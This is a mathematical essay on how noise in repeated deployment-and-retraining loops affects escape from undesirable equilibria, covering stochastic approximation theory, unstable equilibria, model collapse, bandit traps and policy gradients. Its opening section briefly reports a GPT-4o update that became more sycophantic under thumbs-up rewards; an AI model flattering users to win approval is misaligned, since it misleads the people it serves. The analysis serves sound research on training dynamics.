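# Whether noise in repeated deployment and retraining helps or hinders escape from undesirable equilibria

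## The retraining loop written as an equation with noise

A retraining loop is a cycle in which a developer deploys a machine-learning model, gathers data that the model's behaviour has influenced, and trains the next version on those data. Recommendation systems, credit scores and chat assistants all go through such cycles. Over many rounds, the model's behaviour may settle into a pattern that people welcome, such as a chat model rarely flattering its users, or one they would rather avoid, such as flattering them nearly always.

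Each round of retraining is partly random because the developer collects only a finite sample of what the model could have written. Stochastic approximation, a branch of probability theory, deals with processes that follow an average tendency plus random error. It can show when the error moves such a process out of an undesirable equilibrium, when it pushes the process into one, and when it makes no difference.

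Suppose a company releases a chat model, and for a month people talk to it and rate, copy or discard its replies. The company keeps the conversations that pass some filter, adds human-written text, trains a new version on both and releases it, and the cycle repeats. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six used people's chats for training by default. Model outputs can also return to training through the web. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, point out that GPT-3.5 learned from web pages collected after GPT-3's release, including texts that people had produced with GPT-3 and thought good enough to publish. They ran a similar loop on planning puzzles and proved that training only on outputs that pass a filter is a special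 case of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which the reward is not explicitly specified.

Such a reward can point in a bad direction. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI thought that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. It began to withdraw the update after three days. This was only one round of retraining, and people cut it short, so it is weak evidence about where many rounds would have led.

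### One round as an equation

Let x(k) be the share of undesirable replies that the model gives in round k. One round of the loop is then

x(k+1) = x(k) + γ(k) [F(x(k)) + noise(k)].

The step size γ(k) is how far the round moves the model towards the newly gathered data. In the company's case it depends on how heavily the new conversations weigh against what the model has already learned. F is the drift, also called the mean dynamics: the average direction of the round with chance removed. If f(x) is the share of undesirable replies that the training data contain on average when the deployed model stands at x, then F(x) = f(x) − x. Putting this in and rearranging gives

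x(k+1) = (1 − γ(k)) x(k) + γ(k) × (the share observed in the new data).

The new model is a weighted average of the old model and the data. Vidyasagar (2025), in *Stochastic Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the fixed-point version of stochastic approximation and restricts γ to values between 0 and 1.

The noise is the difference between a round's actual effect and its average effect. It comes from which people happened to write that month, which words the random sampling picked, and which conversations got a rating. Its expected value, given everything that came before, is zero. A lasting bias therefore belongs in F rather than in the noise. If raters prefer flattery month after month, that preference is part of F, however erratic the individual ratings are. Vidyasagar likewise splits measurement error into a predictable part and a remainder with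 mean zero.

Much recent theory studies F alone. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, analysed a loop similar to the company's. The model produces K candidates, a person picks one with a probability that increases with its appeal, and the developer trains on the picks mixed with a fixed share of reference data. They proved that if the reference share exceeds 1 − 1/K (more than half, for two candidates), the loop has a single equilibrium and converges to it at a geometric rate from any starting point. In their model, "noise" means variation in taste between and within raters, which the equations average out. The model has no finite batches, so it has no noise in the sense used here.

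### Decreasing and constant steps

The recursion goes back to Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*. They considered an experimenter who wants to find the level x at which some response has a given average value, but can only run experiments with random results. Their rule was to try a level, move a little in the direction indicated by the result, and make the moves smaller as the experiments go on. One of their applications was biological assays in which each subject either responds to a dose or does not. They also allowed several observations at each level, using their average in place of a single result. Both features carry over directly to retraining, where a reply is either undesirable or not and each round uses a batch of replies.

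Their conditions on the step sizes have remained more or less standard ever since. The sum of the γ(k) must be infinite, and the sum of their squares must be finite. The infinite sum means that the steps together can cover any distance, so the process won't stop short because it started too far away. The finite sum of squares keeps the accumulated noise bounded, since each round contributes variance proportional to γ(k)². The choice γ(k) = 1/k meets both conditions, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, about 1.64.

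The experimenter of 1951 chose the step sizes to find a solution, whereas a company that retrains its model isn't looking for one, and its step sizes depend on how it handles old data. Suppose it keeps all earlier data and adds the same amount each month. The new batch is then half of the pool in the second month and a third in the third, so the step size in month k is γ(k) = 1/k. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, derives the same step for urns. Adding b balls to an urn that holds N moves the proportions a fraction b/(b + N) of the way to those of the new balls. By this formula, the fraction stays at one half if each month brings as much data as all earlier months together. The step size also stays constant if the company throws the old conversations away and fine-tunes the latest version with the same recipe every time.

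With constant steps, the sum of the squared steps is infinite, and x never settles unless the noise vanishes. It hovers around a resting place at a typical distance roughly proportional to the square root of γ. With steps of 1/k, x settles. Robbins and Monro proved convergence in mean square for their problem, and later work strengthened this to convergence with probability one. However, their theorem assumes there is only one solution, while a retraining loop can have several.

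### A loop small enough to calculate

The following example has two stable equilibria, one good and one bad. The model gives only two kinds of reply, desirable and undesirable, and x is the probability of an undesirable one. Each round goes as follows.

1. The developer draws n replies at sampling temperature T. Temperature is a setting that sharpens (below 1) or flattens (above 1) the model's probabilities, by raising each of them to the power 1/T and rescaling them so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the chance of an undesirable reply is p(x) = x²/(x² + (1−x)²).
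2. The developer mixes in anchor data, meaning data from outside the loop such as human-written text. They make up 10% of the mix and contain no undesirable replies.
3. Training moves x a fraction γ of the way towards the share of undesirable replies in the mix.

The expected share is therefore

f(x) = 0.9 x² / (x² + (1−x)²).

This example leaves out selection by users, which is equivalent to assuming that they keep good and bad replies at the same rate. All the feedback comes from the sharpening, which makes the more common kind of reply even more common in the data.

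A single round shows how drift and noise compare. Let x = 0.6, n = 90 and γ = 0.1, so that the mix holds 90 replies and 10 anchor texts. Each reply has a 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69, chance of being undesirable, so the expected count is 62.3. On average, the undesirable share of the mix is therefore 0.623, and x rises to 0.6023. But the count has a standard deviation of about 4.4. If it is 57, the share is 0.57 and x falls to 0.597. A round starting from x = 0.6 has roughly a one in four chance of lowering x, against the upward drift.

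### Equilibria and basins

To see where the loop goes on average, drop the noise. For small steps the recursion then behaves like the differential equation

dx/dt = F(x) = f(x) − x.

One unit of the time t lasts as many rounds as it takes for the step sizes to add up to one. With γ fixed at 0.1, that is always ten rounds. With γ(k) = 1/k, one unit runs from round 100 to about round 272, and a later one from round 1,000 to about round 2,718, so a loop with shrinking steps gets slower in calendar time. Benaïm (1999) showed in *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* that if F is smooth enough and the noise is bounded, steps like 1/k make the noisy path follow the equation ever more closely over any fixed stretch of t, even when the model's state has many dimensions.

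An equilibrium is a state that the mean dynamics leave unchanged, so F(x) = 0, or f(x) = x. Much of the machine-learning literature says "fixed point" for the same thing. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, a 2026 paper on several models that train on one another's outputs, takes the existence of such a point for granted, because it is hard to prove for many models at once, and examines what happens near it. <br>

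When the retraining loop tracks a single share between 0 and 1, an equilibrium exists. The loop automatically meets the condition that *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) gives as typical, which is that a continuous map takes a closed and bounded set into itself.

In the example, x = 0 solves f(x) = x, since a model that never gives an undesirable reply gathers none. For any other solution, divide both sides by x and multiply out the denominator:

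0.9x = x² + (1−x)² = 2x² − 2x + 1,

which gives 2x² − 2.9x + 1 = 0. The quadratic formula yields

x = (2.9 ± √(8.41 − 8)) / 4 = (2.9 ± 0.640) / 4,

that is, about 0.565 and about 0.885.

An equilibrium is stable if small displacements from it shrink, and unstable if some of them grow. Near an equilibrium, one average round multiplies a small displacement by 1 + γ(s − 1), where s is the slope of f at the equilibrium. In this example, the displacement shrinks if s is below 1 and grows if s is above 1. The slope is f′(x) = 1.8x(1−x)/(x² + (1−x)²)².

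| Equilibrium | Slope of f | Small displacements | Starting points that lead there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | shrink | below 0.565 |
| 0.565 | 1.71 | grow | 0.565 exactly |
| 0.885 | 0.29 | shrink | above 0.565 |

The last column gives the basin of attraction of each stable equilibrium, which is the set of starting states from which the mean dynamics lead to it. With γ = 0.1, a small displacement from 0.565 doubles in about ten rounds. With γ = 1, a start at 0.5 moves through 0.45, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.06 towards zero, while a start at 0.6 moves through 0.62, 0.66, 0.71, 0.77 and 0.83 towards 0.885. The upper equilibrium is worse than the value 0.885 suggests, because users interact with the model at T = 0.5, where 98% of its replies at that equilibrium are undesirable.

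The loop can have two basins because f is curved. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), a paper on performative prediction (predictions that change what they predict), studies loops in which the new model is a straight-line function of the old one. Apart from borderline cases, a straight line has just one equilibrium. If the model's influence on its data is strong enough, that equilibrium is unstable and the loop moves away from it. Hardt showed that suitable regularisation, a penalty on large predictions, then makes the loop converge from any starting point, though to a different equilibrium, because the penalty changes the line. Noise can disturb such a loop but can't move it into a second basin, because none exists.

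Pemantle describes an urn that is closer to the example, in which the majority colour among three draws decides which colour to add. Its equilibria are 0, 1/2 and 1, the same as the example's without the anchor data. Mixing in 10% anchor data moves the boundary between the basins from 0.5 to 0.565 and the bad equilibrium from 1 to 0.885. With an anchor share a, the quadratic becomes 2x² − (3 − a)x + 1 = 0, which has no real solution once a exceeds 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%. Above that share, every start leads to zero on average, so there is no bad equilibrium to escape.

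### What the example leaves out

A single number x cannot fully describe a real model. A language model has billions of parameters, and two versions with the same share of undesirable replies may respond differently to the same training data. The share also varies with the topic, the user and the kind of fault. An equation in x alone is accurate only if x is enough to predict the next round's average, which is a strong assumption. Pemantle notes that with more than one dimension, the mean dynamics can cycle or behave chaotically instead of settling at a point. The example is useful for understanding mechanisms, but its numbers are not forecasts for any product.

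People label equilibria "undesirable" or "aligned", but stability depends on the slope, and the slope at 0.885 would be the same if the replies in question were helpful. Human judgement enters the equation only where people act on the loop, here through the choice of anchor data. If the developer had filled the anchor data with undesirable replies instead, the positions would be mirrored, with stable equilibria at 1 and 0.115 and the boundary at 0.435.

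### Three questions about noise

If the steps satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, the noisy loop in the example converges with probability one to some equilibrium; Pemantle gives the proof for any continuous F in one dimension. The result leaves open which equilibrium that is. The mean equation seems to settle the matter, since without noise a loop that starts at exactly 0.565 stays there, every other loop goes to the equilibrium of its own basin, and none ever changes basins. Noise puts each of these statements in doubt, for different reasons:

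- Can the loop settle at the unstable equilibrium, 0.565?
- Which stable equilibrium does it reach first, 0 or 0.885, if it starts near the boundary?
- Once it has settled near 0.885, can a run of chance events carry it back below 0.565?

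## Why noise keeps the loop from settling at an unstable equilibrium

With noise and steps of 1/k, the loop has zero probability of settling at the unstable equilibrium, 0.565, even if it starts exactly there. Robin Pemantle proved a general version of this in 1990: a stochastic approximation process has zero probability of converging to an unstable equilibrium if the noise near it keeps pushing the process in every direction. This is the clearest way noise helps, but it applies only to equilibria that already repel the loop in some direction.

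### The argument in one dimension

Pemantle's 2007 survey states the one-dimensional theorem for steps of 1/k and an equilibrium p strictly between 0 and 1. Near p, the drift must point away from p on both sides. The average upward and downward parts of the noise there must also stay between two fixed positive numbers, however long the process runs. The upward part equals the noise when the noise is positive and zero otherwise. Under these conditions, x converges to p with probability zero. The condition on the drift concerns only its direction, so the theorem covers even very weakly repelling equilibria.

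The example meets both conditions at 0.565. F is negative just below that point and positive just above it. With 90 replies and 10 anchor texts in the mix, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.046, and its upward and downward parts average about 0.018 each. The step size shrinks over time, but these figures don't, because the developer draws 90 new replies every round.

Noise immediately moves the loop off the equilibrium, because the equilibrium is at 0.56492… and a mix of 100 texts can contain 56 or 57 undesirable ones but not 56.492. Later noise might bring the loop back, so the proof compares how fast a displacement grows with how much noise is still to come.

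Suppose the loop is at the equilibrium in round 100. Round k adds a variance of 0.046²/k², and the terms 1/k² from k = 100 onwards add up to about 1/100. Leaving out the drift, all the future noise therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.046/√100 = 0.0046. From round 400 onwards, it is about 0.0023. The standard deviation of the remaining noise shrinks like 1/√k.

A small displacement from the equilibrium near 0.565 tends to grow while the future noise shrinks. The slope of f there is 1.71, so round k multiplies the displacement by 1 + 0.71/k on average, and over many rounds the displacement grows like k^0.71. A displacement of 0.0046 in round 100 is one standard deviation of the noise still to come. By round 400 it has grown to about 0.012, which is more than five standard deviations of the noise remaining at that point, and by round 1,600 it is nearly thirty standard deviations.

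Pemantle's proof turns this comparison into a statement about probabilities:

1. In any round k, however the process has gone so far, there is at least some fixed chance that noise will carry x a distance of c/√k from the equilibrium, where c is a small constant.
2. From there, there is at least some fixed chance that x never again comes within half that distance. The remaining noise is of the same order as the displacement, and the drift works against a return.
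3. So the chance of not converging to the equilibrium, given everything that has happened, never falls below some positive number. But in any run that did converge, the probability of convergence given the history would have to rise to one. The two are incompatible, so convergence has probability zero.

The straight-line approximation to F leads to the same conclusion more directly. If the loop starts at the equilibrium, its displacement in a late round K is about K^0.71 × W, where W is the sum over all rounds k of the noise in round k divided by k^1.71. The loop can settle at 0.565 only if W is exactly zero. But W has zero probability of equaling any single value, because it sums infinitely many random terms and the noise, before the division, does not die out in later rounds.

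None of this limits how long the loop can stay near an unstable equilibrium. Pemantle's 2007 survey lists as an open question how fast the probability of being near a repelling point falls over time. In the example, the approximation gives a rate of K^−0.71. A loop that is at 0.565 in round 100 has a chance of about one half of being within 0.01 of that point in round 1,000, and about one tenth in round 10,000. With monthly rounds, 10,000 rounds take more than 800 years. If the loop is at 0.565 in round 2, when the step is one half, the chance falls to about one tenth by round 12. A company that keeps all its old data can therefore count on noise to move the model away from the equilibrium only in the early rounds.

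Without noise, the loop stays at the unstable equilibrium only if it starts exactly there. The rounded value, 0.565, is about 0.00008 too high. A noiseless loop that starts at 0.565 with γ fixed at 0.1 passes 0.6 after about ninety rounds and goes on to 0.885. With noise, the loop leaves even if it starts exactly at the equilibrium, and it leaves sooner from starting points close to it.

### Saddle points

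When the state of the model has more than one dimension, an equilibrium can be a saddle point, which attracts the loop in some directions and repels it in others. Suppose the chat model answers questions about medicine and law, x and y are its shares of undesirable replies in the two subjects, and each share follows the running example independently of the other. Each share has three equilibria, so the pair has nine. Four are stable, (0.565, 0.565) repels in both directions, and the other four are saddle points. At (0.885, 0.565), for example, the medical share returns after a small displacement but the legal share moves away. With ten independent subjects there would be 59,049 equilibria, of which only 1,024 are stable, so ruling out the unstable ones removes most of the points where the loop could settle.

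A noiseless loop reaches a saddle from every starting point with y exactly at the boundary. These points form a line in a plane, so they have zero area.

Pemantle's 1990 theorem covered saddles in any number of dimensions, for steps of 1/k, bounded noise and a twice-differentiable drift. It required the saddle to be hyperbolic, meaning that every direction either attracts or repels at a definite rate. Benaïm extended the result in Theorem 9.1 of the 1999 paper. The conditions are, in words:

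- The noise is bounded, and near the equilibrium it has a definite average push in every direction.
- The drift is smooth.
- The steps shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/k.
- In at least one direction, small displacements grow at a definite rate under the mean dynamics.

The remaining directions may attract, repel or do neither. The theorem also rules out convergence to an unstable cycle, in which the mean dynamics repeat the same sequence of states. The proof reduces the problem to one dimension. It constructs a function that measures how far the process is from the set of states that lead into the saddle, and shows that this distance behaves like the displacement from 0.565 described above.

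Noise doesn't have to act in every direction. Brandière and Duflo (1996), in *Les algorithmes stochastiques contournent-ils les pièges ?* ("Do stochastic algorithms avoid the traps?"), proved that a stochastic algorithm does not converge to a regular unstable point of its mean equation if the noise is active in a repelling direction. The saddle at (0, 0.565) meets this condition. The model gives no undesirable medical replies there, so the medical half of the data doesn't vary and the noise acts only on y, the direction in which the saddle repels. The theorem also allows any steps that meet the Robbins–Monro conditions, and it requires the noise to have bounded variance rather than to be bounded. Raimond and Tarrès (2023), in *Non-convergence to unstable equilibriums for continuous-time and discrete-time stochastic processes*, extended this line of results to continuous-time processes.

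In the later note *On strict convergence of stochastic gradients*, Benaïm (2018) pointed out that the proofs establish more than the theorems state. They show that the process is certain to leave some fixed neighbourhood of the unstable point, however late one starts watching. Having zero probability of converging to a point is a weaker property, as Pólya's urn shows. The urn starts with one black and one white ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The proportion of white balls has zero drift everywhere and converges to a random limit, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Any particular value therefore has probability zero of being the limit, even though nothing drives the proportion away from it.

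### Ridges of saddles, and gradient descent

The urn also shows why ruling out convergence to each equilibrium separately may not be enough. In a neural network with more parameters than it needs, saddles often form connected ridges. A process might end up somewhere on a ridge even if it has zero probability of converging to any particular point there.

Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020), in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, ruled this out for stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on a random sample of data. They proved that the method has zero probability of converging to a ridge of strict saddles, that is, saddles where the error curves downwards in at least one direction. The result holds from every starting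 point and for all steps proportional to 1/k^q with q above 0 and at most 1. This includes 1/√k, which fails the second Robbins–Monro condition because the squares add up to infinity. The noise must be bounded, and its average push along every direction must exceed some constant c:

E[max(0, ⟨noise, u⟩)] ≥ c for every direction u of length one.

The theorem covers gradient descent, which moves downhill on a fixed error surface, so it applies to training within one round, where the data are fixed. Across rounds the data change with the model, and the mean dynamics need not lead downhill on any single surface. With one share x they always do, because adding up −F from left to right gives such a surface. With several shares they do so only if influence is symmetric, so that the medical share, for example, influences the legal one exactly as strongly as the legal share influences the medical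 one. Pemantle's survey describes this assumption as quite strong for processes that reinforce themselves. The theorems of Benaïm and of Brandière and Duflo don't need it, so they apply better to the loop as a whole.

### When the drift only touches zero

At every unstable equilibrium considered so far, the drift repels the loop at a definite rate. In the example, this stops being true if the developer raises the share of anchor data to a critical value of about 17.2%. As the share rises, the equilibria at 0.565 and 0.885 move towards each other, and at the critical value they merge at x = 0.707. The curve F touches zero there without crossing it. The drift is downward on both sides, so it moves the loop towards 0.707 from above and away from it from below.

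In *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?*, Pemantle (1991) worked out when a process with steps of 1/k can settle at a touchpoint, which attracts the process from one side and repels it on the other. Let r be the limiting ratio of the drift to the distance from the point as the process approaches from the attracting side. The process converges to the point with positive probability if r is below 1/2 and with probability zero if r is above 1/2.

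The threshold comes from the same two rates as before. A drift of strength r shrinks the distance to the point like k^−r, and the future noise shrinks like k^−1/2. If r is above 1/2, the distance eventually becomes smaller than the noise, so some fluctuation carries the process across the point and the drift on the far side pushes it away. If r is below 1/2, the distance stays larger than the noise, and the process can approach from one side forever without crossing.

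In the example, F is tangent to zero at 0.707, so r = 0 and the noisy loop can settle there. The same is true wherever a smooth curve touches zero. For r to be positive, F needs a corner at the touchpoint, which could happen if the developer started filtering more strictly at exactly that share of undesirable replies.

No developer will hit the critical anchor share exactly in practice, but shares slightly above it also cause trouble. At 18%, the drift near 0.7 is still so weak that the mean dynamics take about 19 units of time t to go from 0.85 to 0.55. That is 190 rounds with γ fixed at 0.1, but with steps of 1/k the round number has to grow more than a hundred-million-fold. With those shrinking steps, the loop would stay near a state that isn't an equilibrium, and the shrinking noise would do little to move it.

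### Replacing noise with a random start

The condition that noise must push in every direction often fails in large models. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness*, give two reasons. First, when a developer trains on a fixed set of N examples, the noise comes from the differences between each example's gradient and the average gradient, and these differences span at most N − 1 directions. ImageNet has about a million training images, while standard vision models have more than ten million parameters, so most directions get no noise. Second, if a model can fit every example perfectly, the noise fades as training approaches that fit.

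Qiu and colleagues proved that the process still avoids unstable equilibria with probability one if its starting point is drawn at random from a distribution with a density. The proof fixes all the random draws in advance, which turns the process into a deterministic one with a different update rule in each round. These rules generally share no fixed point, so the proof first changes coordinates to absorb the accumulated random variation in their slopes. In the new coordinates, all starting points from which the process stays near the saddle lie on a surface with zero volume. A random starting point misses this surface with probability one, whatever the draws were. The argument also covers the common practice of shuffling a dataset and using each example once per pass, where the errors depend on one another and don't average to zero given the past.

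The theorem therefore uses the starting point, rather than noise as the older ones do, to rule out convergence to a saddle. It holds even without noise, a case that earlier work on deterministic gradient descent had covered. Noise isn't needed for this result if the model's initial state is random, but it is needed if the result has to hold for every start, including one at the saddle.

The 2026 theorem doesn't cover a loop in which the model writes its own training data, because it requires the update to change smoothly with the model when the random draws are fixed. In the running example, the batch contains a whole number of undesirable replies, so if x rises slowly while the draws stay the same, that number jumps from 56 to 57 and the update jumps with it. The objection that a fixed set of N examples spans too few directions is weaker here, since each round brings new text. At 0.565 the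 older theorems apply directly, because the noise there is not zero.

### Stable equilibria

The equilibrium at 0.885 attracts from both sides, so the non-convergence theorems do not apply to it. Hill, Lane and Sudderth proved in 1980 that an urn process with a continuous drift in one dimension converges with positive probability to any point towards which the drift leads from both sides. Benaïm generalised this to attractors in any number of dimensions. An attractor is a set of states, such as a stable equilibrium, that the mean dynamics approach from everywhere in some surrounding region. The process has a positive probability of converging to an attractor if the attractor is attainable, meaning that at any time the process still has a positive chance of later entering that region. If it enters late enough, the probability that the remaining noise drives it out again is less than one half.

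In the example, both stable equilibria are attainable from any start strictly between 0 and 1. A start at exactly 0 is different because there is no noise there. All 90 replies in a batch could be undesirable, and enough such batches in a row would raise x above 0.565. Enough batches with only desirable replies would bring it below 0.565. With steps of 1/k, noise can therefore lead the loop to 0.885 even from a start in the good basin. This can be extremely unlikely, though. At x = 0.3, the chance that all 90 replies in a batch are undesirable is about 10^−73.

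A loop that starts near the boundary has a substantial risk of ending up at the worse equilibrium. If it starts at exactly 0.565, it goes to 0 in roughly half of all runs and to 0.885 in the other half. Only the move to 0 is an escape, since at a sampling temperature of 0.5 users find 63% of the replies undesirable at 0.565, none at 0, and 98% at 0.885. In the model with two independent subjects, a start at (0.565, 0.565) leads to each of the four stable equilibria about equally often, and in three of the four at least one subject ends up at 0.885.

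## When the noise dies out at the bad equilibrium

The theorems showing that the loop avoids unstable equilibria assume that there is noise at the equilibrium. There may be no noise at the two ends of the scale, x = 0 and x = 1. If a model never gives a desirable reply, every batch it generates contains only undesirable ones, and training on such a batch can't bring the desirable ones back. This state is absorbing, meaning that the loop can't leave it by chance, because the noise there is zero. Noise can still carry the loop towards such a state, though the noise fades as the loop gets closer.

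### Chance without drift

The effect is easiest to see in a version of the running example with no drift at all. Let the sampling temperature be 1, so that the developer samples from the model's own probabilities. Leave out the anchor data, let users keep both kinds of reply equally often, and set γ = 1, so that the new model copies the share in the latest batch. If m of the n replies are undesirable, then

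x(k+1) = m/n.

The expected value of m/n is x(k), so the expected share stays constant. F is zero everywhere and every share is an equilibrium. The variance of m/n is x(1−x)/n, which gives

E[x(k+1)(1 − x(k+1))] = x − x² − x(1−x)/n = (1 − 1/n) x(1−x),

where x on the right is the share in round k. The quantity x(1−x) measures diversity, being half the chance that two randomly chosen replies are of different kinds. Its expected value shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/n each round and tends to zero, so the loop must end at 0 or at 1. As the expected share never changes, the probability of ending at 1 equals the starting share.

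With n = 100 and 10% undesirable replies at the start, one run in ten ends with only undesirable replies, even though nobody in the loop prefers them, and nine in ten end with none. Without noise, the share would stay at 10% forever. The expected value of x(1−x) falls from 0.09 to 0.033 after 100 rounds and to 0.004 after 300. By a standard approximation from population genetics, runs take about 65 rounds on average to reach 0 or 1: 51 for those that end at 0 and 190 for those that end at 1.

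Smaller steps greatly slow the loss of diversity. With step size γ, expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − γ²/n each round, so with γ = 0.1 it takes about 6,900 rounds to halve instead of 69. If the company keeps all its data and the steps are 1/k from the second round on, the factors multiply to about 0.994, so the loop loses less than 1% of its expected diversity however long it runs. (Pólya's urn settles at a mixed share for the same reason.) When γ is below 1, each new model also keeps part of the old one, so the loop can get closer to an end, with less and less noise, but never quite reaches it.

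### Rare words and narrower answers

The neutral loop is the Wright–Fisher model, which population geneticists use to describe how gene variants spread or vanish by chance. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies it to text. A simple model learns word frequencies from a corpus of M words and writes new text that replaces some fraction of the corpus, and the cycle repeats. A word that fills k of the M positions eventually vanishes with probability 1 − k/M. Replacing a smaller fraction delays the loss but doesn't change this probability. Rare words vanish first. A word that occurs once in 100,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 100,000.

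Riis also ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. After twelve rounds of full replacement, 41% to 47% of the distinct words and 16% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences remained. When each round replaced only half of the corpus, 81% to 84% of the distinct words survived. That is much more than the single-word theory would suggest, since its variance formula gives half replacement three quarters of the noise of full replacement.

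Machine-learning researchers use the term "model collapse" for the loss of variety under repeated retraining. These word models are an extreme case because they give zero probability to anything absent from their training text. A neural language model normally gives every reply some probability, so it has no perfectly absorbing state. In practice the difference can be small, since a reply with a probability of one in a million turns up only about once in 10,000 rounds if each round gathers 100 replies.

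*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural counterpart of the neutral loop, in which a model trains on its own sampled answers without any filter. The average change in the model's parameters is zero, yet the expected entropy, a measure of how varied the answers are, falls. The paper's lower bound on the entropy lost per step is proportional to the squared step size divided by the batch size, the same ratio γ²/n as above.

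They tested this by reversing the sign, so that training lowered the probability of whatever the model had just written. Most steps may well increase variety, since common answers are penalised most often. But the theory still predicts an average decline, through rare but large drops, because the noise still has mean zero and positive variance. Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on school mathematics problems showed such drops.

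The theorem requires entropy to be a concave function of the parameters along every possible update. For a model with two possible replies, whose only parameter is their log-odds, this holds only while neither reply has a probability above about 82%. The theorem therefore explains why variety starts to shrink, but doesn't show that the model ends up with a single answer.

Similar losses can occur without retraining. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models answer questions from retrieved articles, turned the answers into new articles and added these to the sources for the next round. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended with essentially the same answer every time. For a question about the best Twitch streamers, every name ended up in all the answers or in none, and nine repeated runs produced different sets of surviving names. This resembles neutral drift, except that the models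 cited their own articles more often than others of similar quality. The simulations left out the new human writing that would keep appearing on the real web. Both authors work for a marketing firm.

### Locking onto the worse option

In the neutral loop, no drift opposes the noise. *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) showed that even a steady preference for better replies is sometimes not enough to prevent a bad ending.

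In their example, two traders, A and B, manage a fund, and A's share is y. Every day the investors check one trader, choosing A with probability y.

- If they check A and the results are outstanding, which has probability p_A, then A's share rises to y + γ(1−y).
- If they check B and the results are outstanding, which has probability p_B, then A's share falls to (1−γ)y.
- Otherwise nothing changes.

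A retraining loop follows the same rule if the developer collects one reply per round and trains on it only when the user keeps it. In that case, A is the desirable kind of reply, B is the undesirable kind, and y is 1 − x.

The drift is F(y) = (p_A − p_B) y(1−y). If A is better, the drift is positive for every share y strictly between 0 and 1, so the mean dynamics lead to A from any start except y = 0, an unstable equilibrium. At y = 0, the investors never check A, so nothing can move the share. Lamberton and colleagues call this a noiseless trap.

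Whether the process can fall into the trap depends on how fast A's chances shrink during a run of bad luck. Suppose that the investors happen to check only B, and let q(k) be the chance that they would have checked A on day k. The probability that they never check A again is the product

(1 − q(1)) (1 − q(2)) (1 − q(3)) …

Since every q(k) is below 1, this product is positive if the q(k) have a finite sum and zero if the sum is infinite. If q starts at 1/2 and halves every day, the product is about 0.29. If q(k) = 1/k from day 2 on, the product up to day K is 1/K, which tends to zero, so the investors are certain to check A again.

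With a constant γ, each success of B multiplies A's share by 1 − γ. A's share can therefore fall geometrically, so that its sum over time is finite and the worse trader ends up with the whole fund. This happens with probability at least (1−y)^(1/(p_B γ)), where y is A's starting share. For p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.4 and y = 0.1, the probability is at least 59% with γ = 0.5 and at least 7% with γ = 0.1. Lamberton and colleagues also proved an upper bound, which is less than 4% for γ = 0.001, and the probability goes to zero as γ does.

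With decreasing steps of C/(k+C), A's share falls roughly like k^(−C p_B) while the investors check only B. The better trader wins with certainty if C is at most 1/p_B, but can lose if C is larger. It can also lose if the steps shrink more slowly than 1/k, as k^(−0.7) does, even though such steps can meet both Robbins–Monro conditions. With steps of 1/(k+1), the better trader wins with certainty whatever the value of p_B.

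Keeping all the old data therefore has a different effect here than at 0.565, where it made the loop leave the unstable equilibrium very slowly. In the two-trader model, steps like those of a company that keeps all its data guarantee that the better option eventually wins, while fine-tuning the latest version with the same recipe every month leaves a risk of losing that option permanently.

### Commitment in policy gradients

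The same trap exists in reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities to raise the average reward, and usually estimate the adjustment from actions the learner has just sampled. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) examines a popular variant, the natural policy gradient, which divides the update for a sampled action by that action's probability.

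They used two actions with rewards 1 and 0. Let p be the probability of the better action and θ its log-odds. The method subtracts a number called the baseline from each reward. With a baseline of −1, the effective rewards are 2 and 1, so whichever action the learner samples becomes more likely:

- after the better action, θ rises by 2γ/p;
- after the worse action, θ falls by γ/(1−p).

The average change in θ is p × 2γ/p − (1−p) × γ/(1−p) = γ. This is positive for every p, so a learner with exact gradients would reach the better action from any start. But a learner that samples can fail, because every draw of the worse action lowers θ by at least γ, and p then falls exponentially. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the learner got stuck on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs for three increasing step sizes. The paper's lower bound implies that with γ = 0.1 and a start of p = 0.1, the learner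 has at least a 31% chance of never trying the better action.

Noise can have a large variance and still be useless for escape. Here, the variance of the noise in θ grows without limit as p goes to zero, but nearly all of it comes from the chance of drawing the better action. That draw would raise θ enormously, but it becomes so unlikely that it may never happen. In every other round, θ goes down.

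Reducing the variance does not reliably solve the problem either. Chung and colleagues constructed a case with three actions in which the baseline with the least variance can lead to an inferior action, while another baseline with more variance leads to the best action with probability one. The outcome depends on whether drawing an inferior action makes that action more likely to be drawn again.

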